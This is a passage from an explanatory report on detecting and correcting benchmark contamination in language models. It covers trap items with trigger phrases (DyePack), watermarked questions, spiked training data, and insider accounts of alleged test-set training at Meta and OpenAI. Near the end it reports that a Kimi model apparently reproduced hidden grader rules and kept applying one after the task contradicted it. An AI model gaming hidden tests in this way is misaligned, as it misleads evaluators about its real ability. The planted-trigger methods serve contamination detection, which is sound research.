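The ImageNet study shows how much scores can fall when test items are harder. Faulty items can also lower scores. Suppose a model can solve 90% of the questions in both sets, but one in ten of the new questions has a wrong reference answer. The model would score only about 81% on the new set, a gap of nine points without any inflation. Such errors could be common without careful checking. When a second group of annotators solved the 2,108 draft problems for GSM1k, only 1,419 passed. The lower scores on SWE-Bench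 Pro than on SWE-bench Verified are hard to interpret, partly because many of the Pro tasks are broken and partly because they are longer.

A model may also do better on the old benchmark because it was trained on that type of question. In the ConStat experiments, Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than its result on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, would predict. This gap is far larger than the six-point drop on GSM1k. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while the version of MathQA in the experiment required an immediate choice between options. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that this difference, rather than leaked questions, caused most of the gap, because Phi-2's training had focused on written reasoning.

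Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that newer models' advantage on MMLU and GSM8K disappeared after equal practice, also showed that practice could create such an advantage. They fine-tuned older models on multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems from outside the two test sets, which raised the models' scores by about nine points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models' original lead. When they then fine-tuned both these models and the unpractised versions, the difference shrank to less than a point.

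As on ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead on MMLU when the researchers did not list the answer options. Comparing scores with and without the listed options would therefore have shown a gap due to practice alone.

A comparison of old and new questions can also fail to reveal practice, because the gap measures only the part of a model's advantage that does not carry over to the new questions. If a developer trains a model on thousands of problems in the style of GSM8K, its scores on GSM8K and GSM1k should both rise, leaving no gap. The same can happen with leaked questions, if learning them helps with similar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization" in *Soft Contamination* and distinguish it from memorising the items themselves.

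#### Giving every model the same practice

To compare models with different amounts of practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend fine-tuning them all on the same relevant data before the test. Before this adjustment, Pythia did no better than guessing on MMLU, and Qwen 1.5 looked far better than Pythia at the same pretraining compute. Afterwards, both families and Llama 2 followed much the same trend. Models had also appeared to achieve more with the same compute since November 2023, but the adjustment cut this apparent improvement to about a sixth.

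This requires suitable practice material, and the choice affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. The model's score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

They propose using the benchmark's questions instead, without the answers. They first train the model on one question with a known answer to teach it the format. The model then answers each remaining question many times, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that match its most common answer to that question. When they changed the initial question, the final MATH-500 score varied by less than one point.

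In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with additional reasoning training scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. Most of that difference disappeared after Wang and Heckel applied their method to all the models, but the models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of a stronger model kept a consistent advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported improvements in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

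Recall may be part of the explanation too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could recite more than half of the MATH-500 problems, and rewarding its most common answers might bring out memorised ones. The researchers found that models trained on half of MATH-500 did about as well on the other half, but both halves may have been in the original training data. Recall is unlikely to explain everything, because one of their four benchmarks, AIME 2025, is newer than Qwen2.5. They also found a similar pattern in Llama models.

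### What rankings can still show

Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind the work on equal practice, argues that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he points out that rankings from the ImageNet era held up on other datasets, while the accuracy figures did not. By this argument, a benchmark could reliably identify the better of two image classifiers even if its scores poorly predicted how accurate either would be on other datasets. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* similarly distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, which only has to point in the right direction, and as a certificate, which has to give an accurate score.

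Hardt does not think this defence applies automatically to language models. ImageNet models all learned from the same training set, but language models learn from different and often secret collections of text. A weaker model can therefore rank higher because it had more training on the kind of task being tested. In rankings that combine many tasks, adding weak models can also change the order of the strongest ones. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) summarises his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

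He proposes correcting for unequal practice by giving all models the same training before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) found that model rankings initially differed widely between benchmarks, but agreed much more closely after equal practice on every benchmark they examined. Each score then depended almost entirely on one number for the model and one for the benchmark. This is good evidence that differences in practice had been distorting the rankings.

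It is less clear that equal practice can correct for leaked answers. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, contaminated models regained their advantage after identical post-training, but similar practice lowered the scores of the much smaller, heavily contaminated models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained. A model that saw the test answers may still rank too high even when all the models have had the same practice.

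## Planting marked test items before training

Most of the tests described so far depend on assumptions that are hard to check, for example that a file's order was arbitrary or that new questions are as hard as the old ones. Benchmark creators can avoid this by adding random marks to the test items before publishing them. A model that was not trained on the file can match the marks only by luck, and the creators can calculate how likely that is.

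Suppose a benchmark developer writes two equivalent wordings of each of 500 questions and tosses a coin for each question to decide which wording to publish. A model that wasn't trained on the published questions will still assign some wordings a higher probability than others, but this won't depend on the coin tosses. It should therefore favor the published wording about 250 times, with a standard deviation of about 11. The chance of it doing so 290 or more times is about 0.0002. This calculation holds even if the two wordings differ in style or difficulty, because the coin toss alone determined which one was published.

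### Canary strings

The simplest mark is a canary string. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from 2022, has one in each task, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). The string contains a GUID, an identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits that a model has practically no chance of guessing. Developers can delete every document that contains it, and anyone can check whether a finished model can reproduce it.

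The filter works only if developers use it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that a canary does not stop a developer who wants to train on the benchmark. Such a developer can delete the string and keep the questions. Honest developers can also miss copies of the tasks reposted without the string.

GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have all reproduced the BIG-bench canary string, according to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. If a model does this without web access, the string was in its training data, but the benchmark's tasks may not have been. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* goes further than the evidence when it infers from the recitation that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. The string also appears in online posts, and many other benchmarks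 include it in their own longer canaries, as *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* notes.

Recall of the tasks themselves is better evidence. The base version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of code from four of 19 BIG-bench tasks, according to jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024).

Google filters by searching for the benchmarks' contents rather than the canary string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* considers this weaker, because it misses benchmarks that Google did not think to exclude. Someone with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that it is stronger, because it also catches test questions in documents without a canary. Each method finds documents that the other misses, so a developer would do best to use both.

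### Trap items with random wrong answers

A trap item changes the answers of a model that trains on it, whereas a canary only marks the file. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method named after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to stain stolen money. The benchmark's creators add a trigger phrase, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!", to some of the questions and set a randomly chosen option as their reference answer. A model that trains on the file tends to learn to pick that option whenever it sees the phrase.

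In a demonstration on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, a tenth of the items were traps. Llama 2 7B Chat chose the planted option for 9.2% of the traps before training and 97.5% after one pass of fine-tuning on the file.

A single trigger phrase is not enough to accuse anyone. If a clean model picks the same option whenever it is unsure, there is a one in ten chance that this is the planted option. DyePack therefore uses several phrases and draws a planted answer for each one separately. The tester finds the model's most common answer to each phrase and counts how many match the planted answers. With B phrases and K options, the probability that a clean model gets at least τ matches is

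P = Σ C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i), summed from i = τ to B

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases out of B. With eight phrases and ten options, the probability of at least one match is 57%, so one match means nothing. The probability of at least seven is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or about 7 in 10 million, and the probability of all eight is 1 in 100 million.

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned five models on each of three datasets. With eight phrases, the contaminated models matched all eight in 13 of the 15 cases, while the clean versions never matched more than one. With one phrase, two of the five clean models matched on MMLU-Pro, so the test could not have distinguished them from contaminated models.

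The weakest result was for Llama 2 on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, where the planted "answers" were opening sentences such as "I love questions like this!" The contaminated model matched only four of the eight phrases. The paper reports a 5.02% probability of this for a clean model, but its formula gives 0.50%. With six phrases the model also matched four, which is stronger evidence because the probability for a clean model is 0.13%. Adding phrases to a file of fixed size leaves fewer examples of each, so the model learns each less well.

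The false positive rate is a probability over the random draw of planted answers, which happens only once. If several clean models share the same habits, an unlucky draw will produce false matches for all of them. This would be a serious problem with one phrase, but it hardly matters when the false positive rate is 7 in 10 million.

Checking trap items requires only the model's answers, so they work on closed models. Unlike the order test, they also work when a developer shuffles the items. But a model that saw the questions without the reference answers will not learn the planted answers. A developer who spots the trigger phrases can also remove them, so the creators have to keep the traps secret. They also have to leave the traps out of the scores. Cheng and colleagues do not claim to detect every contaminated model. Their main experiments used fine-tuning, so traps may work less well in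 pretraining.

### Watermarked questions

Creators can also mark the wording of the questions and leave the answers correct. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model rephrase each question with a hidden statistical pattern. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses a secret key and the two preceding tokens to select a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list. It then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any token not on the list by e^δ, or about 55 for δ = 4. If two tokens fit equally well and only one is green, the model will choose the green one about 98% of the time. Often only one token fits, so the overall share of green tokens is lower, such as 73% in one rephrased physics question.

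To test a suspect model, the tester feeds it the published questions and records its most probable token at each position. About half of a clean model's predictions should be green, because the key is random. A model that has learned the questions will repeat some of their green tokens. The tester counts each combination of context and prediction only once, so that repeated phrases do not count as separate evidence. In one contaminated model, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green. The standard error is 0.23 percentage points, so the excess is about 13 standard errors and p is below 10⁻³⁸.

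Sander and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on ten billion tokens and inserted the watermarked questions, with answers, between zero and 16 times. The table shows the rise in each model's score and the p-value of the test.

| Copies | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 5,000 MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain, p ≈ 0.5 | no gain, p ≈ 0.5 | no gain, p ≈ 0.13 |
| 4 | +4.3 points, p ≈ 0.001 | +3.1 points, p ≈ 0.06 | +5.1 points, p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
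| 8 | +9.5 points, p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.9 points, p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵ | +10.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +24.9 points, p < 10⁻¹² | +23.5 points, p < 10⁻¹² |

The p-value fell as contamination inflated the score more, so the test was most reliable when the distortion was greatest. It missed contamination that raised the score by three points on ARC-Challenge, the benchmark with the least text. The paper wrongly describes the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean.

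Rephrasing can damage the questions. An eight-billion-parameter model garbled some physics and mathematics questions that a larger model rephrased correctly. One small Llama model scored 42% on the rephrased MMLU questions and 38% on the originals, though it also scored higher on questions rephrased without a watermark. The rephrasing model and the suspect models in the experiments used the same set of tokens, and the test loses power when the token sets differ. A developer could evade the test by rephrasing the questions again.

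#### Keeping the other versions private

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, combine watermarks with a comparison between versions. The creators generate several rephrasings of each question with different keys, publish one at random and keep the rest private. For each question, the tester then calculates

d = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions

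A one-sided t-test checks whether d is below zero on average, as it should be if the model trained on the published version. Averaging over several private versions reduces the influence of any one that is unusually easy for the model to predict.

The researchers continued training a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens that included one copy of each of four watermarked benchmarks. All four p-values were below 0.001. In a different experiment, the order test had missed all three test sets that were included only once. Ordinary membership scores were no better than guessing on these models. Without watermarks, the p-values were between 0.001 and 0.02, so comparing published and private versions already worked, and the watermark made the test more sensitive. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the watermark helps because models memorise slightly less predictable text more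 strongly.

To check that the test was not just detecting a preference for one key, they also watermarked other questions from the same benchmarks with the published key and tested the contaminated model on them. The p-values were between 0.15 and 0.56, as expected for questions the model had not seen.

Their results also show a weakness in *PaCoST*, which compares original questions with a language model's rephrasings. A classifier that only counted words could distinguish human-written originals from rephrasings with an AUC above 0.8 on four of five benchmarks, but could not distinguish rephrasings with different keys. A clean model might therefore treat originals and rephrasings differently in *PaCoST*, but there is no such reason for it to favour the published version here.

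### The Hubble models

Developers can go further than benchmark creators because they control the training data. For *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models with one or eight billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. In each pair, the "standard" model trained on ordinary web text, while the "perturbed" model trained on the same text plus book passages, invented biographies and test items from benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. The researchers removed existing copies of these items from the web text, then randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training data and did not reduce the models' general ability.

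Random assignment avoids the problem that undermined WikiMIA, whose seen and unseen texts came from different years. The table shows the AUC of two membership scores on MMLU items for the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

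Membership inference therefore works well on items that a model has seen dozens of times and hardly at all on items it has seen once. The same number of copies left a weaker trace when mixed into 500 billion training tokens than into 100 billion, which agrees with the earlier evidence on dilution.

The evidence on timing is mixed. Items inserted only in the first quarter of training left no measurable trace by the end, as Bordt and colleagues would have predicted. But the model memorised more when all the copies came in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout training, the opposite of what Bordt and colleagues found. This result supports the Olmo 3 developers' decision to focus decontamination on the later stages.

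Training on test items mostly did not improve the models' performance on other items from the same benchmarks. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, it lowered performance on unseen items. A separate model trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions could not answer the originals. In fine-tuning experiments, however, paraphrases raised scores substantially, so they may be less of a problem in pretraining than in fine-tuning.

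### Correcting a score with spiked items

Even after contamination is detected, the score the model would have had without it remains unknown. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers deliberately insert some test items into the training data at known rates and keep others out. Developers can then use the model's behavior on these seen and unseen items to estimate its exposure to all other test items.

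The correction uses three numbers for each item i:

- eᵢ, the estimated probability that the item was in the training data
- cᵢ, the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without exposure
- yᵢ, which is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not

The exposure estimate starts from a membership score, such as Min-K%++. Platt scaling, a standard method, converts the score into a probability by fitting two constants, a and b, to the spiked items:

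eᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

The estimate of cᵢ can come from a second language model. If that model is confident of the right answer, the question is probably easy. Wei and colleagues compare four estimates of the clean score on n items:

naive = (1/n) Σ yᵢ

reweighted = Σ (1 − eᵢ) yᵢ / Σ (1 − eᵢ)

imputed = (1/n) Σ cᵢ

combined = (1/n) Σ [eᵢ cᵢ + (1 − eᵢ) yᵢ]

The naive estimate is the ordinary score. The reweighted estimate gives less weight to items the model has probably seen. The imputed estimate uses only the predictions, not the model's answers. The combined estimate relies on the answer when an item is probably clean and on the prediction when it is probably exposed.

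| Item | eᵢ | cᵢ | yᵢ | Weight (1 − eᵢ) | Combined credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 |

The model answered three of the four items correctly, so the naive score is 75%. The reweighted score is (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.2)/2.0 = 60%, the imputed score is 1.8/4 = 45%, and the combined score is 2.15/4, or about 54%. Items 1 and 4 account for most of the difference, because the model answered both correctly but they were probably in its training data.

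#### How well the corrections work

Wei and colleagues could check these estimates with the Hubble pairs, because the standard model shows how the perturbed model would have done without the test items. They repeatedly drew test sets of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, and compared each estimate with the standard model's accuracy on the same items. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in points on MMLU. In the last three columns, the contaminated items had 64 or 256 copies in the training data and were all easy, all of medium difficulty or all hard.

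| Estimate | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Reweighted | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Imputed | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

Correction did little for items with one copy. Across five benchmarks, the membership scores had an AUC of at most 0.57 for these items, compared with at least 0.98 for items with 64 or more copies. Even a direct comparison with the standard model, which a real developer would not have, reached an AUC of only 0.60 at one copy. A single copy inflated the benchmark score very little, so leaving it uncorrected did little harm.

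When contamination was heavy and random, the combined estimate reduced the error from 13.1 points to 1.8. It was much less accurate when the leaked items were unusually hard, because reweighting then leaves mostly easier items and the predictions used to fill the gap were too high for the hard ones. When the leaked items were easy, the model would have got them right anyway, and every correction made the estimate worse. Even under heavy random contamination, the combined estimate did worse than the imputed estimate on PopQA, a set of factual questions, with an error of 9.1 points compared with 1.4.

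The researchers also tried a method that needs no spiked items. It flags items using whichever threshold makes the apparent gain from contamination most statistically significant. It typically flagged about 60% of items when 30% were contaminated. On PIQA with one copy, its error was 9.5 points, compared with 0.9 for the uncorrected score.

#### How many items a developer needs

Ten spiked items were enough to calibrate the exposure estimate, because Platt scaling has only two constants to fit. The developer can choose items with different numbers of copies so that the ten cover the whole range. Ten new items would be far less useful as a clean test, since the standard error of a score near 50% would be about 16 points. The estimate of cᵢ took several hundred items to become useful, so the reweighted score is the correction that needs the fewest items.

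The spiked texts need not come from the benchmark being tested. When Wei and colleagues calibrated Min-K% on Wikipedia passages and applied it to heavily contaminated MMLU items, the reweighted score was off by 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 after calibration on MMLU itself and 13.1 with no correction. A developer could therefore spike a general collection of text once and use it for benchmarks created later. Calibration on Wikipedia was less reliable at 16 copies, where it made the MMLU estimate slightly worse than no correction.

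The simulation is easier than real use in some ways. All the contamination consisted of exact copies, so the results may not hold for paraphrases. The researchers also took the answers to clean items from the standard model, which removed random differences between training runs.

Spiking requires the developer's cooperation, and outsiders have to trust the developer's record of which items it inserted. Releasing the spiked data would let auditors run their own analyses. Some developers may be willing, since the developers of the open model Apertus have already inserted canaries to study memorisation. But spiking cannot correct the scores of models that are already trained, and benchmark creators cannot add traps or watermarks to files that developers have already downloaded.

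## What insiders have reported, and how much weight it carries

Statistical tests examine a finished model, so they can show at most that it was trained on test items and how much this raised its score. Someone who worked on the model may know things that leave no trace in it, such as which file the items came from, when in training they were added, who approved the file, and whether that person knew what was in it.

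The strongest outside evidence so far has the same limit. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a November 2026 experiment in which researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and a question, and let each keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other test questions, sometimes in the order of the test file. Across the whole experiment, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval's problems with their reference code, in one case including a typo, and 85.4% of the questions in the science benchmark OpenBookQA with their options and answers, all without having that text in its input.

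ERNIE almost certainly trained on those items, but the experiment doesn't show why. All four models reproduced at least 6.7% of HumanEval, which suggests that copies of it are common on the web. The other three reproduced no complete OpenBookQA questions, so Baidu's data probably contained something that theirs did not. It could have been a mislabelled test file, as with Soofi S, or a deliberate addition. Someone with access to Baidu's list of datasets could probably tell which.

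The same researchers recalculated the scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. The lower figure understates ERNIE's ability, because it would have solved some of the leaked items without the leak.

An insider's knowledge matters most for post-training, where deliberate test-set training has the largest effect and, as Cheng and colleagues note, several of the usual detection tests fail. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how ambiguous the outside evidence can be. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which uses hidden tests to grade an agent's work. On 9 of 63 tasks, the model's output included what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests that were not given in the task, compared with one task for its predecessor. When asked to list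 its instructions, K3.1 Pro included such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for its predecessor.

When asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the task's hidden test checks. A model could have learned conventional ranges from a music textbook, so the comparison with its predecessor is better evidence than this example. An earlier study found that K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule even after the researchers edited the task to contradict it. The model may have read a leaked copy of the tests, or it may have practised on the tasks and learned what earned a reward, and either could happen through carelessness.

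### The anonymous post about Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. About a day later, an anonymous user of 1point3acres, a forum for Chinese speakers in North America, posted an account of how the company had trained them. A translation soon appeared on Reddit.

According to the translation in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*, the post said the internal model was still far behind the best open models after repeated training, so company leaders had "suggested" mixing test sets from various benchmarks into post-training to get results that looked acceptable. The post mentioned a deadline at the end of April. Its author said they had asked to resign and to be left out of the Llama 4 technical report.

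The post describes a suggestion. It doesn't say which benchmarks the leaders meant, who made the suggestion, or whether anyone carried it out, although the author's resignation implies that the author believed someone had. Some retellings presented the suggestion as something already done. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reports an allegation that the leadership had mixed in the test sets.

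The versions differ in a similar way on the one claim in the post that outsiders could partly check. In Neowin's version, the author had "heard" that Meta's vice-president of AI resigned for the same reason. The translation in FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* states the resignation and its reason as fact. FastML notes that Joelle Pineau, a vice-president who led Meta's fundamental research group, had announced her departure on 1 April.

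The post's mention of Pineau's departure adds little to its credibility, because the news was public several days before the post appeared. The post's explanation for her departure is also unsupported. According to VentureBeat, her group was separate from the one that built Llama 4. She wrote that she was leaving with "nothing but admiration and deep gratitude for each of my managers", and she promoted the Llama 4 release that weekend. A departing executive might say such things anyway.

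The claim that the model had disappointed the company also fits other reporting. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* cites a report in The Information that Meta had repeatedly delayed the launch because the model fell short of internal expectations. But a hoaxer could have read that report or guessed from the poor reviews, which the post mentions.

Readers doubted the post from the start. VentureBeat called it unverified and reported doubts about its authenticity, and FastML wrote that it might be "bait". Although harshly critical of the models, the essay *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* judged the accusation probably false. It argued that Meta would not have gone that far and had no need to, since a developer that trains on more than 22 trillion tokens has to work hard to keep benchmarks out of the data. By this argument, the models could be contaminated even if the post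 was invented.

### Replies from Meta

Within days, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, publicly wrote that the claim about training on test sets was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users had noticed to hosting services that had not yet set up the models properly.

This explanation has some support, as FastML reports that Llama 4's scores rose after the testing company Artificial Analysis adjusted its prompt format. But faulty set-ups would only explain why some users got poor results, not whether test items were in the training data. Al-Dahle offered no evidence on that question beyond his word.

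A second denial came from someone closer to the work, Licheng Yu, a research manager who led the reinforcement learning on text and images for Scout and Maverick. According to DataFunTalk's *Meta AI VP Responds to Llama 4 Controversies*, which republished a report from the Chinese outlet APPSO, Yu replied in the comments under his own name that the team had not overfitted to test sets. He should have known what data went into the reinforcement learning, which is part of the post-training at issue in the anonymous post. He could not necessarily vouch for the other stages, and he had his job and reputation to protect.

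Yu's denial probably deserves more weight than the anonymous post. He gave his name, had a documented role in the project, and would have suffered if a colleague had later proved him wrong. The post's author risked much less and may never have worked at Meta.

### The model on LMArena

Another discovery that weekend made the post seem more plausible. Meta had advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, which put it second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta disclosed in small print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation. The Verge reported that this was not the model the public could download.

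LMArena said on 8 April that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head comparisons and added the public version of Maverick to the ranking. FastML reports that the public version ranked just ahead of GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Singh and colleagues later counted 43 private Meta variants on the site, including 16 on its separate ranking for models that handle images.

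This is good evidence that Meta presented a misleading score, but it isn't evidence of contamination. Visitors to LMArena write their own questions, so there is no answer key to leak. Al-Dahle's denial could be true even though the advertised rating belonged to a different model. The episode may show that Meta was willing to bend benchmarking norms. But this was a much milder offence than training on a test set, since Meta disclosed the custom version in small print and the site's rules did not explicitly forbid it.

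### What Yann LeCun said

In January 2026 the Financial Times published *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, Heikkilä's interview with LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. She wrote that LeCun admitted the "results were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. She put only the first statement in quotation marks.

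The practice can mislead readers even when no test items have leaked. Suppose one variant of a model scores 80% on mathematics and 60% on programming, and another scores the reverse. A results table that listed the better score for each subject would show 80% on both, although neither variant scored that well on both.

LeCun's statement does not confirm the anonymous post, which alleged something else. He did not mention test sets in the published interview. Slashdot's headline, *'Results Were Fudged': Departing Meta AI Chief Confirms Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation*, is accurate if "manipulation" means choosing a different model for each benchmark, but a reader who remembered the post could easily take it as proof of the post's claim. Slashdot also puts quotation marks around the part about different models, which makes Heikkilä's paraphrase look like LeCun's own words.

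LeCun may not have known much about it first-hand either. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had recently said he had almost nothing to do with the company's language models after the first Llama. He may have heard about the benchmarks from colleagues, or he may have been describing what had been public about LMArena since April 2025, in which case his statement is not independent of the earlier discovery.

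LeCun also had reasons to be critical. He had come to see language models as a dead end, he complained that Meta's product teams ignored his researchers' ideas, and he was raising money for a company with a different approach. None of this makes the statement false. He spoke under his own name about people he had worked with, and his wording was mild for someone with a grudge.

He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "really upset" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. That reaction would make sense if staff had trained on test sets, but also if they had only embarrassed the company on LMArena or built a disappointing model.

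Kahn (2026) goes a little further than LeCun. In *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, published in Fortune, he writes that Meta itself "later admitted" using unreleased versions of Llama 4, fine-tuned for specific tasks, to raise its scores on those tasks. He does not say where Meta admitted this, though in 2025 the company acknowledged one such version, the chat model on LMArena. Kahn does not mention test sets.

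### Outside tests of Llama 4

Meta published the weights of Scout and Maverick, so outsiders can test them for contamination, but few results bear on the allegation. *LastingBench* (2025) compared models on original and rephrased versions of questions about a given text. Maverick's score stayed at 67% on one set and fell from 68% to 62% on the other. The six-point drop could be due to chance if the set was small. With 200 questions, for example, each score would have a standard error of about 3.3 points. Rephrased questions also miss much of the score inflation that new questions reveal, so the unchanged score is not strong evidence that Maverick is uncontaminated.

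*Llama 4 looked great on the leaderboard*, a newsletter from the investment firm Forgepoint Capital, discusses whether Meta taught to the test and points to MATH-P, a benchmark of slightly altered mathematics problems. Comparing scores on the original and altered problems would be more relevant, but a small alteration can make a problem harder, so a drop in score would need checking against models known not to have trained on the test set.

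Maverick also did badly on several benchmarks that Meta had not reported. In one user's test, it solved 16% of the 225 programming tasks in the Aider polyglot benchmark, well below the scores of older models of similar size. Training on test sets would produce this pattern of high published scores and poor results elsewhere, but so would reporting only the best benchmarks, or hosting services setting up the model wrongly.

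A better test would apply the *ConStat* method to new questions like those in the benchmarks Meta reported. Even a large and significant result would not show whether anyone had acted on the suggestion described in the post.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The other well-known insider report concerns access to a benchmark. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Its main protection against contamination was keeping the problems unpublished. At first, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%.

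In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on the FrontierMath dataset wrote on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known OpenAI was paying for it. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions".

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for a holdout of 50 problems, which Epoch AI was still finalising and for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the commissioned problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else, so OpenAI had access that its competitors lacked.

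Besiroglu had explained that the contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI later confirmed that it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, but said it had been free to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. Some contributors knew that an AI company was involved, but many did not. Epoch AI accepted that it should have told them systematically, and promised to disclose funding and data access to future contributors before they take part.

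None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI and Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. Nat McAleese, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had not used the data at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the o3 score was genuine but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation.

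An agreement not to train on the problems would still let OpenAI test many versions of a model on them and keep the best. If McAleese's statement is accurate, OpenAI did not do this for o1 and o3, but outsiders had no way to check the statement.

The holdout allows a partial check. If o3's score came from exposure to the solutions, the model should do worse on problems whose solutions OpenAI never had. But 50 problems are too few to detect a moderate difference. If a model's true accuracy is 25%, the standard error is about six points on the holdout and nearly seven for the difference between the holdout and 250 other problems, so only a gap of about 13 points or more would be statistically significant. OpenAI would also have the holdout's questions, and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

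The contractor's report was much more useful than the anonymous post about Llama 4 because Epoch AI could check the claim against its own contract. Epoch AI confirmed it, even though doing so was embarrassing.

### How to weigh a report

These cases suggest asking whether a report is firsthand and whether it describes an act or only a proposal. A witness who saw a file list or sat in the meeting can misunderstand what it meant, but one who heard about it from a colleague may also repeat the colleague's mistakes. A proposal is weaker evidence than an act because many things managers suggest are never done.

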